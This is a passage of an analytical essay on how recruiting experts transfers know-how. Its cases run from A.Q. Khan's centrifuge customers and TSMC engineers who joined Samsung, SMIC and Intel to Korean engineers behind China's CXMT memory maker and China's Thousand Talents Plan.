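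This would explain why Iran took so long and why Pakistan did worse than Kemp's average. However, Montgomery observes that countries seeking help are often those least able to use it, and they might have been slow anyway. North Korea also does not fit the argument well, since it got a large plant running within about ten years of receiving Khan's machines. And buying illegally from Khan exposed countries to foreign spies, a risk that an employer who openly hires an engineer would not face.

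Libya's case cannot settle the dispute because the country ended its programme before anyone could see what it would do with most of its order. It gave up partly to end sanctions that were damaging its economy, and it was still importing parts in October 2003. The Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* reports that the programme's last leader and one of Gaddafi's sons both thought Libya had been five years from being able to build a weapon. It calls this estimate clearly unrealistic, and both men had reason to exaggerate what Libya had given up. Still, Libya abandoned Khan's machines only six years after the first ones arrived, whereas Iran needed about twenty years to go from its first parts to testing a better design.

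## Engineers who moved from TSMC to Samsung and Chinese chipmakers

A government that wants a bomb can tolerate slow, expensive and unreliable centrifuges, but a chipmaker has to make good chips cheaply and in large numbers because it has to sell them. Several companies have tried to learn how by hiring people from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker. The best-known recruit, Liang Mong-song, went to Samsung and later to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and both companies advanced quickly after he joined. Liang's former boss joined a start-up in Wuhan that never made a chip.

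### Process generations and yield

A contract chipmaker manufactures chips that other companies design. Apple and Nvidia design their own processors and pay TSMC to make them. TSMC and its rivals compete largely on how small they can make transistors. Every two or three years they introduce a new process generation, which fits more transistors into the same area. Newer generations have smaller numbers in their names, such as 28-nanometre (nm), 14 nm and 7 nm. The numbers no longer describe the size of any part of the chip, and TSMC's 16 nm generation competed directly with Samsung's 14 nm.

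Each generation needs a new process recipe, the ordered list of steps, settings and materials by which a factory makes a chip. A recent recipe has around a thousand steps, and almost all of them have to go right. If every step succeeds equally often and failures are independent, then

yield = (success rate of each step)^(number of steps)

If making a chip takes 1,000 steps and each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, the yield is only 37 percent. At 99.99 percent the yield is 90 percent, so the factory gets almost two and a half times as many working chips from the same silicon. In practice a few bad steps usually cause most of the failures, and engineers have to find them.

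That search is slow, so experience is valuable. A wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once, takes two or three months to go through all the manufacturing steps. An engineer who changes an early step may have to wait that long for the result, while someone who saw the same defect at another factory can go straight to the likely cause. The remedy may still need adjusting because the other factory had different machines. Intel used to duplicate its own factories in detail, under a policy called "Copy Exactly", because tiny differences could lower the yield.

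TSMC values even its older recipes highly. In a criminal case over a 0.13-micron (130 nm) process, it argued that a rival with its secrets could copy its success and learn much faster (智慧財產及商業法院, *刑事裁定 115年度刑營秘聲字第7號*, 2026, an order of Taiwan's intellectual property court). TSMC had a legal reason to stress the secrets' value, but the argument is plausible when each test of a process takes months.

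### Liang's move to Samsung

Liang had worked at TSMC for 17 years and was a senior director of research when he left in 2009. He had been a doctoral student at Berkeley under Chenming Hu, whose group developed the FinFET, a transistor in which current flows through a thin upright fin. The gate, which switches the current on and off, wraps around the fin and controls the current better than a gate on a flat surface. Chipmakers needed FinFETs because flat transistors leaked too much current as they shrank.

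According to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), a Taiwanese law firm's account, Liang went to teach at South Korea's Sungkyunkwan University, whose main backer is Samsung. His non-compete agreement with TSMC ran out in February 2011, and he became a chief technology officer at Samsung that July. TSMC had given him shares worth NT$46 million (about $1.5 million) for observing the agreement, according to 章's *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* (2026), a Taiwanese law article.

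TSMC sued him. Its former chief counsel, Dick Thurston, told Patterson (*TSMC Sues Over Trade-Secret Leak to Samsung*, 2015) that "we needed to send a message to Samsung, employees and other competitors". TSMC was first worried about its 28 nm process.

The first court forbade Liang to reveal TSMC's secrets or to tell Samsung about TSMC's research staff, whom Samsung might have tried to recruit. It did not bar him from working for Samsung, because his non-compete had expired. An appeal court barred him from Samsung until the end of 2015, citing the university's ties to the company. Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld the ban in August 2015. By then the ban had about four months left, and Samsung had been mass-producing 14 nm chips for at least six months.

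### What the court found and what others inferred

PhoneArena's headline, *Court rules that Samsung stole trade secrets from TSMC*, goes further than the ruling. TSMC sued Liang, not Samsung. In the passage that 章 quotes, the Supreme Court held that an employer can seek a ban even after a non-compete ends if someone has infringed its secrets or is likely to, and the ban is necessary to prevent this. TSMC therefore did not have to prove that Samsung had used any of its secrets.

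TSMC relied on the American legal idea of inevitable disclosure, which holds that some people cannot do a similar job for a rival without using their old employer's secrets. 章 gives the example of an employee whose old team once made a disastrous mistake. If the new team is about to repeat it, even an honest person will speak up, so knowledge of past failures is especially hard to keep out of a new job.

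TSMC also submitted a comparison of the two companies' chips. PhoneArena describes evidence that the chips became extremely similar between the 65 nm generation and the 14 and 16 nm ones. TSMC inferred that Liang was responsible, and the Taiwanese magazine *CommonWealth* considered him a big reason Samsung reached 14 nm first. MacTech (2015), citing EE Times, says only that the leak "may have helped" Samsung catch up.

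The similarity is weaker evidence than it sounds, because chipmakers buy machines from the same suppliers, read the same research and take each other's chips apart. Liang could have remembered much about TSMC's 28 nm process, which was in development when he left. But TSMC did most of its work on 16 nm after 2009, so he could not have taken a finished 16 nm process to Korea. If he made a large difference at 14 nm, his judgement about how to develop a process was probably the reason. For instance, press accounts credit him with urging Samsung to concentrate on 14 nm instead of the intermediate 20 nm generation.

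### What Samsung already had

Samsung was already the world's largest maker of memory chips and had manufactured the iPhone's processors since 2007. Its researchers had published on FinFETs in 2003, and from 2004 it developed processes jointly with IBM and several other chipmakers. In January 2011, six months before Samsung formally hired Liang, this alliance announced that at 20 nm it would form the transistor's metal gate late in the manufacturing process, as Intel and TSMC did. At least one of the similarities with TSMC would therefore probably have appeared without Liang, unless he was already advising Samsung from the university.

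Samsung announced mass production of 14 nm chips in February 2015, 43 months after Liang's official start. TSMC followed with 16 nm about half a year later. Intel had beaten both in 2014.

Nobody knows when Samsung would have finished without Liang. If it would have tied with TSMC, he saved it about six of 49 months, or 12 percent. If it would have finished a year behind, he saved it 18 of 61 months, or 30 percent. Both figures are based on giving Liang all the credit for Samsung's lead, but some surely belongs to Samsung's own engineers.

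Samsung's lead did not last long. Apple split its 2015 iPhone processor order between Samsung and TSMC, then gave TSMC the entire 2016 order.

### Liang at SMIC

Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC in October 2017, but SMIC had been hiring from TSMC long before that. In 2003 TSMC sued, alleging that SMIC had recruited more than 100 of its employees and obtained secrets through some of them. A California jury found against SMIC in 2009, and SMIC settled for $200 million and a block of its shares. Yet those earlier recruits, and any documents they brought, had not made SMIC a close competitor. When Liang arrived, it was still struggling with yield at 28 nm, which TSMC had been producing for six years.

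Under Liang, SMIC began volume production at 14 nm in the last quarter of 2019, roughly four years after TSMC's equivalent. In 2014, the Chinese government had set a target of mass production at 14 or 16 nm by 2020. If SMIC would have met that target at the end of 2020 without Liang, he cut the remaining time by a third, from about 38 months to 25. But SMIC's trouble at 28 nm suggests that it might well have missed the target without him, in which case he saved more time.

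Liang's own estimate was much higher. In a resignation letter of December 2020 (he ended up staying), he wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had taken SMIC from 28 nm to 7 nm in about three years, work that would normally take ten or more. That would cut the time by at least 70 percent. But he had good reason to emphasise his achievements, because he was quarrelling with the board, which had just appointed his former boss as vice-chairman without consulting him. SMIC's progress was also easier because TSMC had already shown that it was possible.

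SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by mid-2021, about three years after TSMC started. The analysis firm TechInsights took one apart in 2022 and thought its design looked like a close copy of TSMC's. Liang had left TSMC nine years before it produced 7 nm chips, so any copying must have depended on later recruits, other leaks or the study of finished chips.

### Working without the best lithography machines

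SMIC could not buy the equipment that TSMC used for its later generations of chips. Lithography machines use light to print a chip's pattern on the wafer, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines, and it told Reuters that it had never sold one to a customer in China (*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, 2025). The United States began pressing the Netherlands to block such sales in 2018 and restricted American exports to SMIC in December 2020.

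SMIC therefore made its 7 nm chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use a wavelength of 193 nm. These machines can print finer patterns if the factory exposes the same layer several times, which is called multiple patterning. Each extra exposure adds steps and must line up with the earlier ones, which tends to lower the yield and raise the cost. TSMC's first 7 nm chips also used DUV, so SMIC knew the method could work, but TSMC then moved to EUV. By late 2025 SMIC had a denser process than its 7 nm one, but it still fell short of the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung had introduced in 2020.

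Liang's letter listed work towards 5 nm and 3 nm that could not go ahead until EUV machines arrived, even with engineers who knew exactly how to use them.

### HSMC, the Wuhan company that never made a chip

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, or HSMC, started in November 2017 with a plan to spend 128 billion yuan (about $18 billion) on making 14 nm and then 7 nm chips. In 2019 it hired Chiang Shang-yi as chief executive. He had run TSMC's research and been Liang's superior there. HSMC also recruited dozens of other TSMC engineers and managers.

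HSMC did not have the money. Private investors with no background in chips owned 90 percent of it and had apparently paid in none of the capital they had promised, so the local government paid much of the cost. Unpaid contractors sued the company. In December 2019 HSMC held a ceremony for the arrival of a DUV machine from ASML, and within weeks it had mortgaged the unused machine to a bank. Chiang left in mid-2020. The district government took over the company that November, and early in 2021 HSMC told its remaining staff to leave.

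The Wuhan case is poor evidence on whether TSMC's know-how can move, because the recruits never had a working factory to use it in. It is better evidence on how experts choose employers. The recruits had real expertise, but the owners who hired them were pretenders. Beverly had the reverse problem in the 1780s, when the mill's owners could not tell a skilled spinner from a pretender.

SMIC, by contrast, had working factories, paying customers, state money and thousands of engineers when Liang arrived. Even with better funding and Chiang in charge, HSMC would have needed years to build up its factories, customer base and workforce to that level.

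### Lo Wei-jen and Intel

TSMC's most senior recent loss is Lo Wei-jen, who helped bring its 5, 3 and 2 nm generations into production. He had worked at Intel for 18 years before joining TSMC in 2004. According to 章, TSMC moved him in March 2024 to an advisory post with no authority over research, but he kept asking research staff for meetings and material about future processes. He retired in July 2025, aged 75. According to TSMC's statement in Tom's Hardware, when its general counsel asked about his plans at an exit interview on 22 July, Lo said he would join an academic institution. In October he became an executive vice-president at Intel.

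TSMC sued him on 25 November 2025, alleging that he broke his non-compete agreement. According to TechNode's (2025) summary of the complaint, TSMC also alleges that before he retired he sought out confidential information on its 2 nm process and on A14, a later generation. 章 repeats an allegation that he left with dozens of boxes of notes on the 2 nm process. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told employees that he saw "no merit to the allegations", and Intel says it forbids the use of other companies' secrets.

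No verdict had emerged by July 2026. In February the court let TSMC freeze up to NT$750 million (roughly $24 million) of Lo's assets if it put up NT$250 million as security, according to a later order, 智慧財產及商業法院's *民事裁定 115年度民聲字第12號* (2026). A freeze keeps assets available to pay possible damages but does not decide who is right. Prosecutors opened their own investigation. After TSMC sued, they raided Lo's homes and seized computers, according to ChannelNews' *Ex-TSMC Executive’s Homes Raided Amid Trade Secrets Dispute with Intel*. *Taiwan Erases TSMC Executive From ITRI Website After He Joined Intel* (Zafar, 2026) reports that they also asked to seize his shares and property.

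It is too early to tell whether Lo has helped Intel. Intel's 18A process, which competes with TSMC's 2 nm, was already in production in the month he arrived. Even if Intel does well with its next generation, it will be hard to separate what Lo learned at TSMC from what he had learned at Intel before 2004.

The boxes, if they exist, would matter because details of a current process are hard to remember. In another case, Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former TSMC yield engineer who had joined a subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker. They say he persuaded ex-colleagues to show him 2 nm files, which he photographed to help his new employer improve its etching machines. He apparently needed the files even though he knew TSMC's factories from working there. In July 2026, prosecutors also indicted a former TSMC manager for allegedly trying to leak core technology to China, according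 to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (2026).

### Former ASML engineers in China

China has also recruited people who know how to build the machines that SMIC cannot buy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. The machine was completed in early 2025 and produced EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. Reuters relied mainly on two anonymous people with knowledge of the project.

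In 2019 China began recruiting chip experts from abroad aggressively, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Recruiters especially sought recently retired Chinese-born engineers because they faced fewer professional constraints. Some recruits worked under false names, and one recognised former ASML colleagues who were doing the same. Lin Nan, who had headed ASML's work on light sources, joined a Shanghai institute, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

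The two sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. But the project also had parts from old ASML machines, components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, and about 100 recent graduates who took machines apart and reassembled them on camera. Huawei coordinated thousands of engineers across the wider effort.

The prototype's main weakness is its optics. An EUV machine produces light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, then focuses that light with extremely precise mirrors. ASML buys its optical systems from the German company Zeiss, so ASML's former employees would not necessarily know how to make them. A Chinese institute in Changchun found a way to get EUV light into the prototype's optics, but they still need a lot of refinement. Gordon Teal had a similar problem at Texas Instruments, where his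 skill with crystals was of little use without DuPont's silicon.

ASML took 18 years to get from its first EUV prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. The Chinese government wants working chips from its prototype by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Even the 2030 date would mean five years instead of 18, but the recruits don't explain the whole difference, because China can copy a working machine, while ASML had to find out whether EUV would work at all.

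In July 2026 the EUV machine was still years from production, according to Potkin, in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. But a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer. It reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The company had absorbed teams from Chinese lithography firms, so this progress may owe more to experience gained at home than to foreign recruits. The machines needed more testing and remained far behind ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase cautioned that making a few machines is different from making ones that maintain their yield and reliability over thousands of wafers.

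### From arrival to production

| Recruiter | Recruits arrive | First result | Competitive production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, 14 nm | Liang, July 2011 | Test-chip designs ready to manufacture, December 2012 | February 2015 |
| SMIC, 14 nm | Liang, October 2017 | Process ready for customers to try, August 2018 | Volume production in late 2019, four years behind TSMC |
| SMIC, 7 nm | Liang, October 2017 | Chips on sale by mid-2021 | Mainly for Chinese customers, at higher cost than TSMC's |
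| HSMC | Chiang and others, 2019 | None | None |
| Intel | Lo, October 2025 | None yet attributable to him | None yet attributable to him |
| Chinese EUV project | ASML veterans, from 2019 | Prototype producing light, early 2025 | Working chips expected between 2028 and 2030, competitive ones later |

The short gaps in the first two rows are a reason to be careful about crediting Liang. Samsung had test designs ready 17 months after he formally joined, and SMIC was offering 14 nm to customers after only ten. Developing a new generation from scratch normally takes several years, so both companies must have made substantial progress before he came. At SMIC he probably rescued a struggling programme rather than starting one. The 7 nm process is better evidence of what he could add, because SMIC developed it almost entirely under him.

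## Chinese memory chips built with Korean and Taiwanese engineers

The companies Liang Mong-song joined already manufactured chips, but Chinese memory makers had to start almost from nothing. In 2016 no Chinese company mass-produced DRAM, the main type of computer memory, and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States made nearly all of it. Several Chinese ventures hired groups of people from these companies. One, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), started in Hefei in 2016 and is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM producer. Another, Fujian Jinhua, lost its American equipment suppliers shortly before it was due to start production, and a third, a factory in Chengdu, stopped after making test wafers.

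### Why a DRAM recipe is hard to copy

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) holds the data that a computer is working on. Each cell stores one bit as electric charge in a capacitor, and a transistor connects the capacitor to the wires that read and write it. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite every cell many times a second. A 16-gigabit chip has about 17 billion cells. The cells are hard to shrink because each capacitor must hold enough charge to read. Manufacturers therefore build capacitors as very tall, narrow cylinders, which must not lean, touch each other or leak too quickly.

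Samsung's process recipe for memory chips has roughly 600 steps, each with its own machine, temperature, pressure and other conditions. A rival can buy a finished chip and slice it open, but the slice doesn't show how hot the furnace was or which layers the factory etched away during production, including the moulds in which the capacitors form. The steps also affect each other, since heat late in the process can move atoms that an earlier step put in place.

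The best-documented Korean cases concern Samsung's 18 nm process. News reports often call it "10-nanometre" technology because the industry groups everything from 19 nm down to 10 nm as the 10-nanometre class. According to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology*, Samsung spent five years developing the 18 nm process. Prosecutors put the cost at 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion).

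### The case against CXMT

Prosecutors in Seoul say that CXMT planned from the beginning to use Samsung's recipe. Their evidence includes a plan called Project Hefei from August 2016, about two months after the company was founded. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* gives the alleged timetable. CXMT would obtain the recipe by September 2016, recruit key Samsung engineers by October, finish development in July 2017, and start making 10,000 wafers a month in August 2018.

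CXMT offered former Samsung staff at least twice their old salary after tax, according to *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026), a Korean report based on the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo's coverage of the trials. Prosecutors say members of a later development team each received 1.5 to 3 billion won (about $1 million to $2 million) over four to six years. Some Koreans joined under the name of a fertiliser company that CXMT had set up, and CXMT executives called Samsung "Yellow Mountain".

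In December 2025, South Korean prosecutors announced charges against ten people. *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT* (Yang, 2025) reports that prosecutors allege a Samsung researcher who was about to join CXMT copied hundreds of process steps by hand. CXMT then used the notes to reconstruct the process, adapted and tested it for its own machines, and reached mass production in 2023. Prosecutors also allege that CXMT obtained SK Hynix technology through a supplier. VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* dates this transfer to June 2020 and reports that CXMT's materials matched Samsung's by 98.2 percent.

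The match is between documents, not chips. If accurate, it is strong evidence of where CXMT's recipe came from, but it is little help in judging how much work remained. By prosecutors' account, CXMT had the notes in September 2016 and needed about seven more years to mass-produce the chips.

### Verdicts and denials

Korean courts have convicted several people, including Kim, a former Samsung manager who became CXMT's first head of development. According to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, prosecutors sought 20 years in prison for Kim and ten for a supplier's employee, who received two and a half. An appeal court sentenced Kim to six years, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court sent the case back because the lower court had not ruled separately on obtaining, using and passing on the secrets.

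Jeon, who had spent 28 years at Samsung, was sentenced to seven years in prison in April 2026. An appeal court cut the sentence to five years in October (이, 2026, *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*). The court found that he had gathered information on equipment spending for Project Hefei but had not directly taken part in development, and it gave him credit for testifying in a related case. Park, the engineer whom investigators accuse of copying the recipe, is a fugitive in China.

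CXMT declined to comment on the December charges, but in 2019 its chairman, Zhu Yiming, said the company had started from more than ten million technical documents left by Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2026) confirms that CXMT acquired Qimonda patents and also recruited people from Qimonda, Infineon, Micron and Taiwan's memory industry. These were legitimate sources of know-how, but Qimonda collapsed years before anyone made 18 nm memory, so its files could not have contained a finished recipe for it.

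### Copied notes or engineers' memories

Prosecutors and defendants in the trials disagree directly about how much a group of recruits can rebuild from memory. Prosecutors say that CXMT first tried to work out the 18 nm process from the experience of former Samsung employees, and failed. Dexter (2026) reports in *Подробный план по краже технологий Samsung появился через пару месяцев после основания*, a Russian summary of Korean court reporting, that CXMT's plan named particular suppliers and machine models only after the company allegedly obtained the documents. Most of the other defendants say they developed the process by pooling what they remembered, and did not know that anyone had stolen a recipe.

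Jeon said at his first trial, where he denied the charges, that process engineers could reproduce the recipe from memory. On appeal, when he was asking for a lighter sentence, he said that this was impossible. Each answer suited him at the time. He also estimated equipment costs at Samsung rather than working as a process engineer, and he testified that he knew nothing about the 18 nm process itself.

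Jeon's knowledge of equipment spending is more useful. In 2018 CXMT ordered 1.5 trillion won of equipment at once instead of buying it in stages. Jeon testified that no company would do this without a recipe it knew would work, which made him "100 percent" certain that the recipe was Samsung's. This inference is reasonable for a private company, but a company with government backing might take a bigger gamble.

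The number of steps is better evidence. Prosecutors told the appeal court that CXMT's recipe grew from 536 steps to 615 after one specialist joined, so the earlier version already had 87 percent as many steps as the later one. That is impressive if the engineers wrote it from memory. But according to Jeon it was still a poor recipe, and the count does not show how many of the 536 steps had the right settings or were in the right order, which matters because a single bad step can ruin a wafer.

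Reports differ on whose expertise was decisive at CXMT. 이 credits a specialist in ion implantation, which fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Implanted atoms form no visible layer, so other engineers could easily have left out some implantation steps. 채 credits Park, a process designer who had worked on Samsung's 18 nm memory and allegedly copied the recipe onto 12 notebook pages. After Park arrived, CXMT quickly completed the 615-step process and hardly changed the order of the steps again.

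If those 12 pages covered the whole recipe, they held about 50 steps each, or roughly one line per step. Only an experienced engineer could have made much use of such notes. Park brought that experience to CXMT along with the notes, so their separate contributions can't be measured. Prosecutors say investigators also found photographs of the recipe on a server, so the notes may not have been CXMT's only copy. Most likely, the earlier recruits could supply most of the outline, and the notes supplied the order and the exact settings that people forget. Engineers then had to make the recipe work on different machines, which they could not have learned to do from any Samsung document.

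### Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua, another state-backed company that started in 2016, tried to acquire know-how through a partner. It paid United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), Taiwan's second-largest contract chipmaker, to develop a DRAM process that both could use. UMC mainly made logic chips and had no advanced DRAM process of its own, so it hired people from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary. The subsidiary's former president, Stephen Chen, became a senior vice-president at UMC and recruited engineers from his old company. Son and colleagues describe how one of them downloaded about 900 confidential Micron files just before resigning. After UMC's IT department found Micron material on an employee's machine, the engineers got two laptops that were not connected to the company network.

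In October 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying Jinhua without a licence. A few days later American prosecutors announced charges against Jinhua, UMC, Chen and two of the engineers. The American specialists installing Jinhua's machines left, and UMC suspended its work on the project. Jinhua could not finish equipping its nearly complete factory.

UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Jinhua denied the charges, and a judge in San Francisco acquitted it in February 2024 after a trial without a jury because prosecutors had not proved that it misused Micron's secrets. The acquittal does not contradict UMC's plea, since UMC admitted what its own employees had done and prosecutors still had to prove Jinhua's part in it. The acquittal came more than five years after the equipment ban and did not lift it.

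We can therefore learn very little from Jinhua's failure about whether Micron's former staff and files could have produced a working DRAM process, because the staff never got to run one in a fully equipped factory.

### Choi Jin-seog's factory in Chengdu

Choi Jin-seog had held senior posts at Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) and was well known in the industry for raising yields. He set up a DRAM company, Chengdu Gaozhen, with money from Chengdu's city government. Seoul police said in September 2024 that the company began building its factory in January 2021, finished it that December and produced test wafers in April 2022. The police alleged that it used Samsung's 20 nm-class technology, and arrested Choi and a former Samsung researcher.

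The company made test wafers fifteen months after construction began, which is extremely fast. The police said chipmakers usually need four or five years to develop a generation of DRAM. But the company never reached mass production. A test wafer shows only that a factory can complete the manufacturing steps, and the chips on it may not work well enough to sell.

Police said their investigation had stopped the factory. They had an obvious reason to take the credit, but Korean engineers who feared arrest would also have had a reason to leave. Money may also have been a problem, because memory prices collapsed in the second half of 2022 and the company had nothing to sell. The venture was built around Choi, so jailing him would put it at serious risk, and he was already in legal trouble before the Chengdu arrest. In 2023 prosecutors had charged him with stealing Samsung's factory plans to build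 a copy in Xi'an, a project that fell through when its Taiwanese investor withdrew. Choi denied those charges.

### Why only CXMT succeeded

| | CXMT | Fujian Jinhua | Chengdu Gaozhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | State backing that lasted through years of losses | State backing | City backing, with no income from sales |
| Equipment | Large order in 2018 | American suppliers cut off in October 2018 | Enough for test wafers |
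| Recruits | Koreans from several specialities, plus people from Germany, Taiwan and Micron | Former Micron staff, mostly working at UMC | Choi and other Koreans |
| Documents | Samsung's recipe, allegedly | About 900 Micron files, held at UMC | Samsung's 20 nm-class process data, allegedly |
| Time before production or interruption | 3 to 7 years | Under 3 years | About 2 years |
| Result | Mass production | No large-scale production before the ban | Test wafers |

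All three ventures or their partners allegedly had access to a competitor's files, so documents do not explain the difference. The quality of the leading recruit does not explain it either, because Choi was at least as distinguished as anyone at CXMT.

Equipment and time explain more of the difference between CXMT and Jinhua. The United States did not impose a ban on CXMT like Jinhua's in 2018, the year CXMT placed its big equipment order, and CXMT could then spend years correcting its process. CXMT was not mass-producing anything either when it was the age at which Jinhua lost its suppliers. Someone comparing the two at the end of 2018 would have had little reason to say that CXMT had absorbed more know-how.

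The mix of recruits probably helped too. Jeon testified, according to TechSpot, that CXMT at first lacked basic laboratories and had no plans for its own research. Cohen and Levinthal's argument about absorptive capacity implies that such a company should have struggled to use outside knowledge. CXMT partly got around this by hiring many of the people who would have to understand the recipe, including process designers, an implantation specialist and someone who knew what the equipment should cost. Jinhua's recruits, by contrast, mostly worked for another company across the Taiwan Strait.

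There are only three ventures, and governments interfered with at least two, so nobody can tell how much each factor mattered. Concluding that copied recipes work when enough people come with them would be especially risky, because only CXMT had time to test this.

### How much time CXMT saved

Counting from its founding in 2016 to the prosecutors' date of 2023 for mass production, CXMT took about seven years (T1). Two assumptions about T0, the time it would have needed without either the recruits or the alleged documents, give quite different results:

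| Assumption | T0 (years) | Time saved (years) | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production would have started two years later | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| CXMT would have had to add Samsung's five years of development to the time it actually took | 12 | 5 | 42% |

The two-year figure comes from Tom's Hardware, which reports that CXMT began mass production "two years earlier than expected". Whoever made that forecast may already have known that CXMT was hiring Koreans. If so, the forecast is not a true T0 and the estimated saving is too low. Tom's Hardware also dates production to 2024, which would lower the share slightly, to 20 percent.

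The five-year figure assumes that CXMT would have had to repeat all of Samsung's work before starting on what it actually did. That probably exaggerates the time saved, because CXMT could have developed a process while building the factory, and it already knew that 18 nm memory was possible because Samsung had made it. But Samsung had made DRAM for over thirty years, and a beginner might need much longer than five years to do the same research.

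The result also depends on the end date. CXMT announced in September 2019 that it was making DDR4, a standard type of DRAM, on what it called a 19 nm process. If that process already relied on Samsung's recipe, the know-how took three years to become useful rather than seven, and a five-year saving would be 63 percent of T0. CXMT was still a year behind the Project Hefei timetable, although it had the people and allegedly the recipe that the timetable called for.

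### What CXMT can do now

Son and colleagues cite figures from the research firm Omdia showing that CXMT's share of the DRAM market rose from 1 percent in 2022 to 7.6 percent in the first quarter of 2026. 권 (2026) reports in *中 CXMT, 4F² 시제품 검증…'세계 최초 양산'은 미지수* that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan, 613 percent more than a year earlier. A memory shortage has made DRAM expensive, so revenue has certainly grown faster than CXMT's skill.

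CXMT is much further behind in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks DRAM chips to supply data quickly to AI processors. In October 2026 Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that the company would begin making HBM3E although as little as 20 percent of its output was usable. 권 puts the usable share at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, so CXMT has to make 2.3 to 3.5 times as many stacks as SK Hynix to get the same number of usable ones. Samsung and SK Hynix already sell the next generation, HBM4.

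Stacking magnifies small differences in skill. If a stack has eight layers and fails when any layer fails, a 70 percent yield requires each layer to succeed about 96 percent of the time, while a 25 percent yield requires about 84 percent. The gap between CXMT and SK Hynix may therefore be smaller at each step than in the final yields, but customers can only use complete stacks.

A normal company would probably wait for a better yield, but CXMT is going ahead because export controls make it hard for Chinese customers to buy such memory abroad. The same controls limit which machines CXMT can import (Hess, 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*), so missing know-how is not the only reason for the low yield.

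CXMT's newest DRAM design is a better test of whether the company can work unaided. Engineers measure a memory cell's area in units of F², where F is the width of the smallest feature a process can print. Current cells take up 6F². CXMT is developing a 4F² cell, which takes up a third less area because its transistor stands upright. With the old layout, a manufacturer would have to shrink F from 18 nm to about 14.7 nm to get the same reduction. The new layout is therefore attractive to a company that has trouble buying the best lithography machines.

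On 30 October 2026 CXMT said it had verified a prototype and would send server memory samples to customers by the end of the year. No company yet mass-produces 4F² memory, so CXMT cannot have copied a finished production recipe for it. It could still have learned from competitors' research. Jie (2026), in *China's CXMT pushes into next-gen DRAM, but can it compete on cost?*, reports that Samsung presented a working 4F² prototype in February, and SK Hynix has also published research on the design. Micron doubts the design will save much money, because there is a limit to how tightly manufacturers can pack the capacitors. CXMT disagrees, saying the layout of the whole circuit matters.

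CXMT still relied on Korean recruits in senior positions nine years after it began hiring them. Chen and Hsiao report in *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT* that three people charged in October 2025 held key research and development posts there. This fits Singh and Agrawal's finding that firms can depend on their recruits for years. CXMT verified its prototype about a year after the three were arrested, so it evidently managed without them, although much of the design work may have been done before they left.

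The prototype is good evidence that CXMT can now design something new. CXMT has not announced a yield or a date for mass production, so the prototype does not yet show that the company can manufacture the design competitively.

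## State recruitment of scientists: China's Thousand Talents Plan

CXMT hired Korean engineers to make one kind of chip. The Chinese government began the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008 with a much vaguer aim, to bring home scientists who had built careers abroad and let them do good research in China. Few were coming back on their own. More than nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026).

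### What the plan offered

The plan was originally for academics, executives and entrepreneurs under 55. The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) reports that Li Yuanchao, who ran the Communist Party's personnel department, expected the party to persuade people to return for good. Cities announced targets, and inland Jinan promised 150 recruits, more than it could realistically attract. But in a sample of 501 of the first 1,500 recruits, 73.5 percent had part-time posts, which usually meant two or three months a year in China.

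The Young Thousand Talents branch, which began in 2010, accepted only people who would move full-time. Applicants had to be under 40 and have a foreign doctorate or several years of research experience abroad.

| | Thousand Talents, full-time | Thousand Talents, part-time | Young Thousand Talents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal payment on arrival | 1 to 1.5 million yuan | None | 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) |
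| Money to start research | 3.5 million yuan | 500,000 yuan | 1 to 3 million yuan |

Full-time recruits to the main plan got an extra 400,000 yuan a year, and part-time recruits got 30,000 yuan for each month they spent in China.

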